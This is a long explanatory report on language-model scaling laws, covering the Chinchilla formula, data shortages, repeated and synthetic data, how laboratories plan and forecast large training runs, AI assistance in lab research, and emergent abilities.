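It gives a size exponent of 0.51 and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, so all three methods now agree. The ratio is still uncertain for larger runs, and at 10²⁶ FLOP the data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40. The individual constants are even less certain. When Besiroglu and colleagues put back five unusual runs they had excluded, B rose from about 2,085 to 12,530, but the recommended ratio rose only to 25.6. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that this fragility is common. Different choices in training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work.

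### What ten times the compute buys

The corrected formula shows how much each way of spending compute should lower the loss.

| Settings | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split equally | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
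| Ten times, all in size | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| Ten times, all in data | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.082 | 0.032 | 1.931 |

By this formula, Chinchilla's split was almost exactly the best one, since α × A/N^α and β × B/D^β are equal at the best split and Chinchilla's values were 0.0283 and 0.0275. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's larger size lowered the model-size term by 0.03, but its smaller dataset raised the data term by nearly 0.06. A run with Chinchilla's proportions could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

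Most of the loss is irreducible, so ten times the compute, split equally between model size and data, lowers the total loss by only 2.7 percent. The reducible part falls by about a third, from 0.157 to 0.104.

Loss also changes very little near the best split. Putting all the added compute into model size, or all of it into data, still gets more than 80 percent of the improvement. If a developer started from Chinchilla and followed the 2020 rule for a tenfold increase in compute, the loss would be about 0.001 higher than with an equal split, far less than the variation between random seeds. After a thousandfold increase, the part of the loss above the floor would be about 14 percent larger. This helps explain how laboratories could follow the wrong rule for two years without noticing.

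An error in the formula's constants can matter more than an error in the split between model size and data. Even with unrounded constants, the uncorrected formula predicts a loss of 1.921 for Chinchilla. The fitting program stopped too early, which shifted this prediction by as much as a tenfold increase in compute would.

### Training small models past the optimum

The compute-optimal rule does not account for the cost of running the model after training. Each token a trained model reads or writes takes about 2 × N operations, so a smaller model is cheaper to run. Developers therefore train many small models on far more text than the rule recommends, which is called overtraining. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Meta's first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was trained on about 143 tokens per parameter, its successor on 286, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 1,875.

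By the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size, with 35 billion parameters, could match its loss if trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, which would take about 30 percent more compute. The smaller model would use less compute for each token it processed afterwards, and this would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. That is not many for a popular product. The updated version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) cites a report that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day in 2024. At that rate, the smaller model would make up the extra compute in about three weeks.

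Shrinking the model further soon takes much more training compute. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need about 29 trillion tokens and five times as much training compute to match its loss. By this formula, no amount of data would let a model a tenth of Chinchilla's size match that loss, because its size term alone would be 0.182, more than Chinchilla's size and data terms combined.

Can small runs still predict the loss so far from the optimum? Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models on three datasets, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. If M is the number of tokens per parameter and the exponents for size and data are equal, the Chinchilla formula becomes

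L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

where η is half the shared exponent. Overtraining changes the bracket, which sets the height of the curve, but it leaves the exponent on compute alone. On logarithmic axes, models with different values of M should therefore fall on parallel lines, and they did.

Gadre and colleagues used five small training runs, none with more than 411 million parameters, to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. The prediction was within 0.7 percent of the actual loss, and the small runs together used one three-hundredth of the large run's compute. The method was unreliable for models trained on only 5 tokens per parameter. Gadre and colleagues left open whether the benefits of overtraining remain after post-training.

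### How much text is there?

Overtraining increases the demand for text, which was already growing with compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and the average amount of text on a page. Their median estimate for the indexed web in 2024 was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They put Common Crawl, the public archive that most open datasets come from, at 130 trillion, and the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach, at 3,100 trillion.

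Much of this text is of poor quality. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without hurting performance. But developers can train a model on good text several times, which roughly cancels the reduction and leaves an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need the whole stock.

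The largest training datasets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If that growth continued, Villalobos and colleagues expected a single run to use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Overtraining the largest models fivefold would make this happen about a year earlier. These dates are uncertain, partly because the high estimate of the stock is 16 times the low one.

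Messaging apps and closed social platforms each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens of private text, but using all of it would delay running out of text by only about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues also call its use a grave violation of privacy. Paying people to write more is hardly practical, since ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Images and video could supplement text, but by these estimates there is not enough of either to prevent a shortage.

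### Repeating the data

The simplest response to a data shortage is to train on the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this repetition by training more than 400 models, some for as many as 1,500 passes over their data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion different tokens.

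They described the declining value of repetition with a formula for the equivalent amount of fresh data. For U unique tokens repeated R times after the first pass, it is

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

with R* about 15. This makes repeated text worth the following amounts of fresh text.

| Passes through the data | Equivalent fresh data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 times the unique text |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
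| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| No limit | 16 times |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text, but after about 40 passes, further repetition adds almost nothing. In the formula, surplus parameters also have diminishing returns, and they lose value faster than repeated tokens do. When data is short, developers should therefore put more of any extra compute into further passes and less into model size. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with 25 billion unique tokens. A model with 27 percent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule recommends, trained for more passes, had lower loss than a model that followed the rule.

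These results apply to repeating a whole dataset. Repeating a small part many times can harm the model. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1 percent of the data 100 times significantly degraded the model.

Their formula has a more serious gap, since it implies that extra passes can stop helping but never do harm. In practice, too much memorising raises the loss on new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in runs with 44 passes, where the final loss was much higher than the formula predicted. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) argues that any scaling law for repeated data has to include this harm.

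Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, traces the problem to the Chinchilla formula, which does not distinguish between tokens seen and unique tokens available. The formula also predicts an infinite loss as the data shrinks to nothing, though a model that has learned nothing has the finite loss of guessing. In Bryant's replacement, the predicted loss rises only to that level. The new formula also allows for overfitting and reduces to Chinchilla's when data is plentiful. Refitted to five published sets of language-model runs, it predicted the held-out larger runs more accurately than rival formulas on all five. It can also include the price of data, in which case it gives Chinchilla's split if data is free, and a smaller dataset with more passes over it as data becomes more expensive.

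*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also joins the two cases in one law, by converting every reused token into an equivalent amount of fresh data. Depending on the settings, compute, data or model size then limits performance. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) covers the common situation where only some kinds of text are scarce, as when a developer has plenty of English text but little in another language.

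### Unlimited compute and fixed data

If compute keeps growing about fourfold a year and web text only 3 percent a year, developers will eventually have more compute than they can use on fresh text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with a fixed set of 200 million tokens and no limit on computation. The usual methods, repeating the data and enlarging the model, soon stopped helping. Too many passes over the data raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

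The main remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero, making memorisation harder. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, the loss fell steadily toward a limit of 3.43 as models grew, while the best loss with the usual methods was 3.75.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better still. Three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower combined loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues suggest that each model learns different features of the same text, so together they learn more from it. With more and larger models, the estimated limit fell to 3.17. The usual methods would have needed 5.17 times as much data to reach that loss.

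The 5.17 figure deserves some caution because it comes from extending one fitted curve along another. Without extrapolation, the best group of five models was worth 3.75 times the data. The experiments also used at most 1.6 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues predict from their curves that the advantage persists with more data, but runs thousands of times smaller than a modern one can't confirm that. Even if it does persist, a fivefold gain is worth less than two years of dataset growth at 2.4 times a year.

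Running a group of models takes a lot of compute, but a single small model can be trained on the group's output. Kim and colleagues had eight models generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model kept 83 percent of the group's improvement. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also studies training with fixed text and unlimited compute, and treats the number of passes over the text and the strength of weight decay as settings to tune for each model size.

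### Filtering the data and adding code

Developers can also filter their text for quality, which can improve the model but leaves less data to train on. Muennighoff and colleagues kept only the quarter of a web dataset that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and repeated it about twice. This improved results on 19 language tasks. Removing duplicated passages and repeating the rest four times did not improve them, but it may have benefits those tasks don't measure, such as less memorisation. The researchers recommend filtering only noisy data.

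Villalobos and colleagues expect only modest gains from selecting data. In one experiment they cite, the best selection helped less than tripling the dataset would have, and in another, selection helped about as much as 20 percent more data.

Researchers disagree about whether better data also changes the best split. The Chinese company DeepSeek found a size exponent of 0.578 on one dataset and attributed it to the quality of the text, which would mean that good data favours larger models. Porian and colleagues got about 0.52 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek's budget was large enough that its models trained on the same text more than once, which would have made further training less useful.

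Code can make up for some of the missing text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's training text with Python code and saw no decline on language tasks. Scores on two tasks, one of them a test of reasoning, rose sharply as soon as they added any code. They estimate that doubling the data with code and then training on all of it four times would be about as good as using eight times as much unique text.

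### Training on text written by models

OpenAI reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year, which is close to the amount of high-quality text in Common Crawl. The data shortage would disappear if such text were as useful as human writing, but the evidence that Villalobos and colleagues review is mixed. A model's output can lose some of the variety in the human text it learned from. When each new model trains on the previous one's output, these losses accumulate and the text becomes increasingly uniform and unrealistic, which researchers call model collapse. Several studies found that mixing in human text or making the synthetic text more diverse reduces the problem.

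Kim and colleagues found that synthetic text can help even when it comes from a model no better than the one being trained. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of real text, had it generate more text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on both. The new model's loss was clearly lower than the first model's, and about equal to the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained on the real text alone. The generated text contained no facts beyond those in the real text, so the new model probably improved by combining what the first model had learned with what it learned from the real text, much as a group of models combines what each has learned. Such synthetic text helps a model use its data more fully, but the data still limit how much it can improve.

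Synthetic data can add new information if something outside the model checks it. A program can confirm that a proof is valid or that code passes its tests, and the rules of a game determine who won. Synthetic data has worked best where such checks are available. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples. Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways around a shortage of text, but were unsure whether this success would extend to ordinary language, where quality is much harder to check.

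## How do laboratories organise and forecast a large training run?

Much of the work on a large training run happens before the run begins. Researchers try ideas on small models, measure the promising ones on a series of larger runs, and test the combined recipe at a moderate size before they commit a whole cluster of chips for months. They start small because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), extensive tuning of a model as large as GPT-4 is not feasible. Researchers also use the forecast from the small runs to check whether the large run is going well.

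### The scaling ladder

The small runs behind a forecast form a scaling ladder. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one in unusual detail. Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters at compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. For each budget, the researchers found the model size with the lowest loss, much as Hoffmann and colleagues had done. The best number of training tokens followed

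D = 0.29 × C^0.53

Meta extended this curve to its planned budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the compute of the largest of the small runs. The extrapolation gave a model with 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. The model Meta actually trained had 405 billion parameters and used 15.6 trillion tokens, about 39 per parameter, which is nearly twice Chinchilla's ratio.

The published constants give a different result from this recommendation: 10.5 trillion tokens and a model with about 605 billion parameters. Rounding explains only part of the gap, since even the highest values that round to 0.53 and 0.29 give 14.3 trillion tokens. However, the curves of loss against model size became flatter as compute grew, and Meta concluded that small changes in the split between parameters and tokens would hardly affect the large model's performance.

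*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to results from 485 published models. Predictions were usually most accurate when they came from models close in size to the target model. But results also vary with the random seed, so training several small models is sometimes more useful than training one larger model. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), the small runs used only about 1 percent of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters.

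Meta also used small runs to choose its data. The researchers trained several small models on each candidate mixture, used them to predict how a large model trained on that mixture would perform, and then trained a larger model on the best candidate as a check. The final mixture was about 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in languages other than English.

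Meta tested small specialised datasets by taking a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters and training it on 40 billion more tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. The dataset under test made up 30 percent of those tokens and the usual mixture the rest, and the researchers judged the dataset from the finished model's scores. They used this method because building a ladder for every such dataset would have taken too much compute.

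### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Lourie and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings on their small models, which would be infeasible on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Laboratories therefore need a way to find good settings on small models and transfer them to large ones. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) proposed one, called maximal update parametrisation, or μP.

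The method accounts for how the best learning rate depends on a model's width. Each unit in the network multiplies the signals from n units in the previous layer by separate parameters and adds up the results. Adam, a widely used optimiser, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate η at every step, almost regardless of the size of the error signal. Many of these changes push the unit's output in the same direction, so the output shifts by an amount proportional to n × η. If the network becomes ten times as wide and η stays the same, each step shifts the output ten times as far. A learning rate that worked well for the small model may then make the large one unstable. Setting η in proportion to 1/n keeps the shift the same at every width.

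μP applies this reasoning to each part of the network. With Adam, the hidden layers get a learning rate proportional to 1/width. The input embeddings keep the same rate at every width, because looking up a token does not involve a sum over the width. The model's final outputs also need scaling down as the network widens. Under these rules, the best learning rate for a narrow model is close to the best one for a wide model, and researchers can tune the narrow one and copy its settings. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for the version of GPT-3 of the same size, and the tuning cost only 7 percent as much as the large run.

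Four of the paper's authors, Jakub Pachocki, Nick Ryder, Szymon Sidor and David Farhi, also had leading roles in GPT-4's pretraining, though OpenAI has not published the settings it used. Meta's settings for Llama 3 look close to what the μP rule would give. The width doubles from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion one and again to the 405-billion one, while the peak learning rate falls from 0.0003 to 0.00015 to 0.00008.

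A large run can differ from a small one in training length as well as width. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024) found that longer training needs a lower learning rate, so a rate tuned on short runs will be too high for a long one. The best rate falls along a regular curve, so researchers can estimate it from shorter runs. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) tested models with up to 10 billion parameters and found that the transfer worked in most important cases but failed in a few. A laboratory that relies on μP therefore still has reason to check the settings on a model of intermediate size.

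### Which changes go into the run

Many changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so testing a change only on a small model can mislead a laboratory. Meta added the training questions from two mathematics benchmarks to the last stage of training. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0 percent on one benchmark and 6.4 percent on the other, but the 405-billion-parameter model barely improved.

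For this reason laboratories compare whole curves. If the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.15) with the existing recipe, and a proposed change lowers it by 5 percent at every size, the two curves are parallel on logarithmic axes. The change then has the same effect as using about 1.4 times as much compute, whatever the model's size. If the change also makes the loss fall more slowly, as C^(−0.145), its advantage is still 5 percent at the smallest run, but shrinks to 2.8 percent with a hundred times the compute and disappears at about 28,500 times.

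A fading gain of this kind is hard to detect. If the loss above the floor is 0.8 for the smallest run, it will be about 0.4 for a run with a hundred times the compute. At that scale, researchers would have to distinguish a lasting advantage of 0.020 from a fading one of 0.011. Neither is larger than the usual variation between random seeds, about 0.02, so a reliable decision takes repeated runs, a longer ladder, or both.

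In a recorded discussion of GPT-4.5 in April 2025, OpenAI staff said they started from a configuration they already trusted and added changes to it. They tested whether each improvement persisted as the models grew, because many changes that helped small models did not help larger ones.

The opposite mistake is to reject a change whose benefit appears only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. In an invented example, using this design is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A laboratory that tested it only on the smallest runs might reject it as too much trouble.

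Laboratories also consider criteria other than loss, such as the computation needed to run the finished model. The technical report on Kimi K2 (2025), a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a test of doubling the number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate tokens to one another. Doubling them lowered the loss by 0.5 to 1.2 percent but would have raised the computation needed to run the model on very long texts by 83 percent, so Moonshot kept the smaller number.

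### Rehearsal, launch and monitoring

A rehearsal run uses the full recipe at a fraction of the final size. It can reveal failures that could not be predicted from the loss curves of very small models. Moonshot rehearsed with a 53-billion-parameter model and a new optimiser, and found that some values in the attention mechanism grew past 1,000, which can make training break down. The team added a rule that capped them at 100. Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any spikes in its loss.

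DeepSeek wanted to train its V3 model with less precise arithmetic, which is faster. According to its technical report (2024), the company compared it with more precise arithmetic on models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and found that the loss differed by less than 0.25 percent. It then used the less precise arithmetic to train the full model, which has 671 billion parameters.

Some developers reduce the risk by keeping the design simple. Meta said it chose a standard transformer for Llama 3 over a mixture of experts for stability. Its engineers also compared the training loss under different ways of dividing the model among chips, which helped them find several numerical faults.

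OpenAI's staff recalled that they usually start a large run with some known issues and fix them as it proceeds. During GPT-4.5's training, they investigated several errors that seemed unrelated, but a single, rarely triggered bug had caused most of them. The bug was in a basic function that adds up numbers, in software that much of the industry uses.

During the run, the team compares the loss with what the small runs led it to expect. A scaling law of this kind predicts the final loss. Partway through, while the learning rate is still high, a healthy run has a higher loss than a shorter run that finished at the same point. But a gap that keeps growing could come from bad data, a software error or faulty chips. The engineers save copies of the model at intervals so they can go back to one from before the trouble started.

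Hardware fails often during large training runs. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 chips, and during one part of the run it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips, 72 from their memory, and 35 from network switches and cables. Another six came from silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. Crashes waste time, but silent corruption can also damage the model. One of the few visible signs may be a training loss that differs from what was expected.

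### The forecasts for GPT-4

Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a sample of its own code that was not in the training set. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used no partial results from the GPT-4 run. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

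This extrapolation is impressive, but outsiders cannot check how impressive it is. *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows the match in a chart and gives no figure for the error. The chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers cannot tell how large any of the models were.

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would write correct programs. The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems in Python. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work, and OpenAI found that its average logarithm over a set of problems approximately followed

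−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The left side is zero for a model that always succeeds. Under this formula, the score can rise sharply while the left side falls steadily. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves the left side, a pass rate of 1 percent on a single problem rises to 10 percent, then 32 percent, then 56 percent over a thousandfold increase in compute.

The small models here had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, because pass rates near zero are very hard to measure, and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training ended, using only information from before the run. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were nearly as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

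This forecast averages the logarithms of the pass rates, whereas the usual benchmark score averages the pass rates directly. If a model solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, the usual score is 50 percent, but averaging the logarithms and converting back to a percentage gives 30 percent. A forecast that leaves out the hardest problems is also of little use for predicting when a model will begin to solve them.

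GPT-4 reversed an earlier trend on a task called Hindsight Neglect. In this task, a model reads about a bet and its result, then judges whether the bet was a good decision given the odds. The correct answer often conflicts with how the bet turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had been less accurate, which is why the task was among the winners of a contest for tasks with that pattern. Extending the earlier curve would therefore have predicted the wrong direction for GPT-4, and OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict.

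### The forecast for Llama 3

Meta used two steps to predict a score on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Small models often do little better than guessing on such questions, but their loss on the correct answers can improve well before their scores do.

Meta therefore fitted a line relating training compute to the loss on the correct answers, using only the small runs of up to 10²² FLOP. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the share of questions answered correctly. The line gives a predicted loss for a planned compute budget, and the curve converts that loss into a predicted score. The forecast for the 405-billion-parameter model was only slightly too low.

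For the second step, Meta also used its earlier Llama 2 models to fit the S-shaped curve relating loss to score. The largest of these had about a fiftieth of the final model's compute, so Meta had to extend this curve much less far than the loss forecast, which it extrapolated by a factor of 3,800 in compute. The method would be harder for a developer without a recent large model of its own. It is also less clean than a forecast from one family, because Llama 2 used a different tokenizer and data mixture.

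### Who does the work

The list of contributors to GPT-4 shows roughly how OpenAI organised the work. Pretraining had separate leads for supercomputing, infrastructure, throughput, optimisation, software correctness, hardware correctness, and architecture and data. Other groups handled images, long texts, reinforcement learning, evaluation and deployment. Two people led the work on predicting capabilities.

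OpenAI credits 24 people with watching over the pretraining run, under the heading "Training run babysitting". They include all 14 people who built the distributed training infrastructure and 7 of the 15 who worked on optimisation and architecture. The overlap makes sense because an unexpected rise in the loss may come from the mathematics or the machines, and the people watching have to find out which.

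Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, describes how teams divide the work in a later interview about GPT-5.5, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. Some teams each try to improve the model for a particular use, such as coding. Others work on abilities that affect every use, such as following instructions or deciding how long to think. Dubois's team gives the other teams experiments representative of the final model, decides which improvements go into the final run, and carries out that run. Perhaps half of the teams get their work into one release, and the rest catch up in the next.

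Dubois says that a cycle of experiments can take months at the early stages but only days in post-training, where teams work closer to the product. During a project, opinion inside the company swings between excitement over a model's early results and disappointment over its weaknesses. A forecast written down beforehand is useful partly because these swings don't affect it.

The number of people needed for a large training run depends heavily on whether anyone has done the work before. OpenAI's staff said that GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people about two years. They thought a team of five to ten could retrain a model like GPT-4 with the methods they had by then.

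### Compute for experiments, and what stays secret

A single ladder uses little compute compared with the final run. Even if Meta had trained a hundred models at the largest budget in its ladder, together they would have used 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 3 percent of the compute of the 405-billion-parameter run. But development takes more compute than a single ladder, because laboratories build many ladders, try many ideas that fail, run rehearsals, and train models that they never release.

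Together these experiments can cost more than the final runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only a minority of it went to the final training runs of released models. The exact share is uncertain because the estimate relies on reported spending and a rough guess at the size of those runs. Still, the cost of a final run can be a poor guide to the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million and stated that this figure excluded all earlier research and experiments.

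Developers differ greatly in how much they publish. Meta published Llama 3's size, data quantities, learning rates and scaling constants. OpenAI, citing competition and safety, did not publish any of these for GPT-4, or its hardware or training compute. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

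Secrecy may make the published forecasts look better, because a laboratory that makes dozens of predictions can choose which to describe and has more reason to describe the accurate ones. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions before future large runs and hoped that others would do the same. Predictions that outsiders could see in advance would be much stronger evidence than a chart released with the finished model.

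### Runs that disappointed

Laboratories rarely announce a failed run, so most accounts come from journalists citing anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs for a project called Orion, then expected to become GPT-5, and that each had fallen short of the researchers' hopes. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indirectly confirmed part of the story when he wrote that Orion would be released as GPT-4.5.

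The staff who built GPT-4.5 gave a different account. They said they had aimed for a model ten times "smarter" than GPT-4, meaning roughly the gain expected from ten times the effective compute, and had achieved it. Both accounts may be true, because a model can reach its predicted loss and still disappoint people who expected a larger change in what it could do. OpenAI has not published the details of the earlier runs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the results fell short of the forecasts or only of what people had hoped for.

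In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly 2 trillion parameters that was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that Meta was delaying it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough over earlier versions. Meta had still not released it at the end of that year, which confirms the delay, but the reported explanation comes from unnamed employees. No public data show whether the scaling curve failed to predict the model's performance, the training recipe was poor, or something went wrong after pretraining.

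### How much of the work AI systems do

AI systems now carry out a large part of this process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. Claude also looks after training jobs. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of them, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little context. In about two hours, Claude tested settings one at a time, found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

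AI models are particularly good at working on the small training runs that make up a scaling ladder. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without changing what it does. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Faster code lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, though the full gain on one small program will not carry over to a large run that engineers have already optimised.

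Choosing what to try is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had chosen an unproductive next step, and asked Claude models to suggest one instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51 percent of the time, and those of the best April 2026 model 64 percent of the time. The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice had been poor.

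Findings by AI systems can also fail to hold at larger scale. In one Anthropic project, a group of Claude agents investigated how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products.

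Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. The figure is much lower than Claude's share of the code because leading a piece of work means directing it as well as carrying it out. The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the steep rise is probably more informative than the exact level. Claude's share of the progress may also be smaller than its share of the work, since the remaining 74 percent may include the decisions that matter most.

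METR tried to measure the effect of AI assistance on progress itself, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up varied from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from other laboratories.

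## Does a lower loss make a model better at tasks, and can the gain be predicted?

A lower loss usually makes a model better at tasks, at least among models trained on the same data. The size of the gain is harder to predict than the loss, because some scores stay flat for a long time before they rise, and a few get worse as models grow.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. When they plotted scores against training compute, some stayed near random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed well above it. Most of their examples use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved problems followed by a new one.

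| Task | Model family | Parameters at which it appeared | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

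These thresholds are approximate. The second-largest GPT-3 model had 13 billion parameters, so an ability that "appeared" at 175 billion could have developed gradually over a 13-fold range of compute. Wei and colleagues also expected better data or training methods to lower the thresholds.

Performance that stays flat as models grow can still improve at a larger scale, as it did on the word-meaning task. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested.

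### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates the jump. Many tests give credit only if every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting all n tokens right is

pⁿ = e^(−n × L)

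where L is the loss per token on the answer. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Answers fully right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 0.223 | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 90% | 0.1 |

When a model's accuracy per token rises from 50 to 80 percent, it has learned a great deal, but it still gets a ten-token answer wrong nearly nine times in ten if its errors are independent. At 99 percent accuracy per token, it gets about 90 percent of those answers right. Small tests make this jump look more sudden, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on 100 questions and seem unable to do the task.

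Errors on different tokens are not really independent, but arithmetic scores still changed much as the formula predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. The share of perfect answers jumped with model size. When the researchers instead scored the same answers by how many digits they would have to change to correct each one, the scores improved steadily with model size. Using more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model got answers exactly right more often than chance. Only four model sizes were available, though, so the steady trend is based on few data points.

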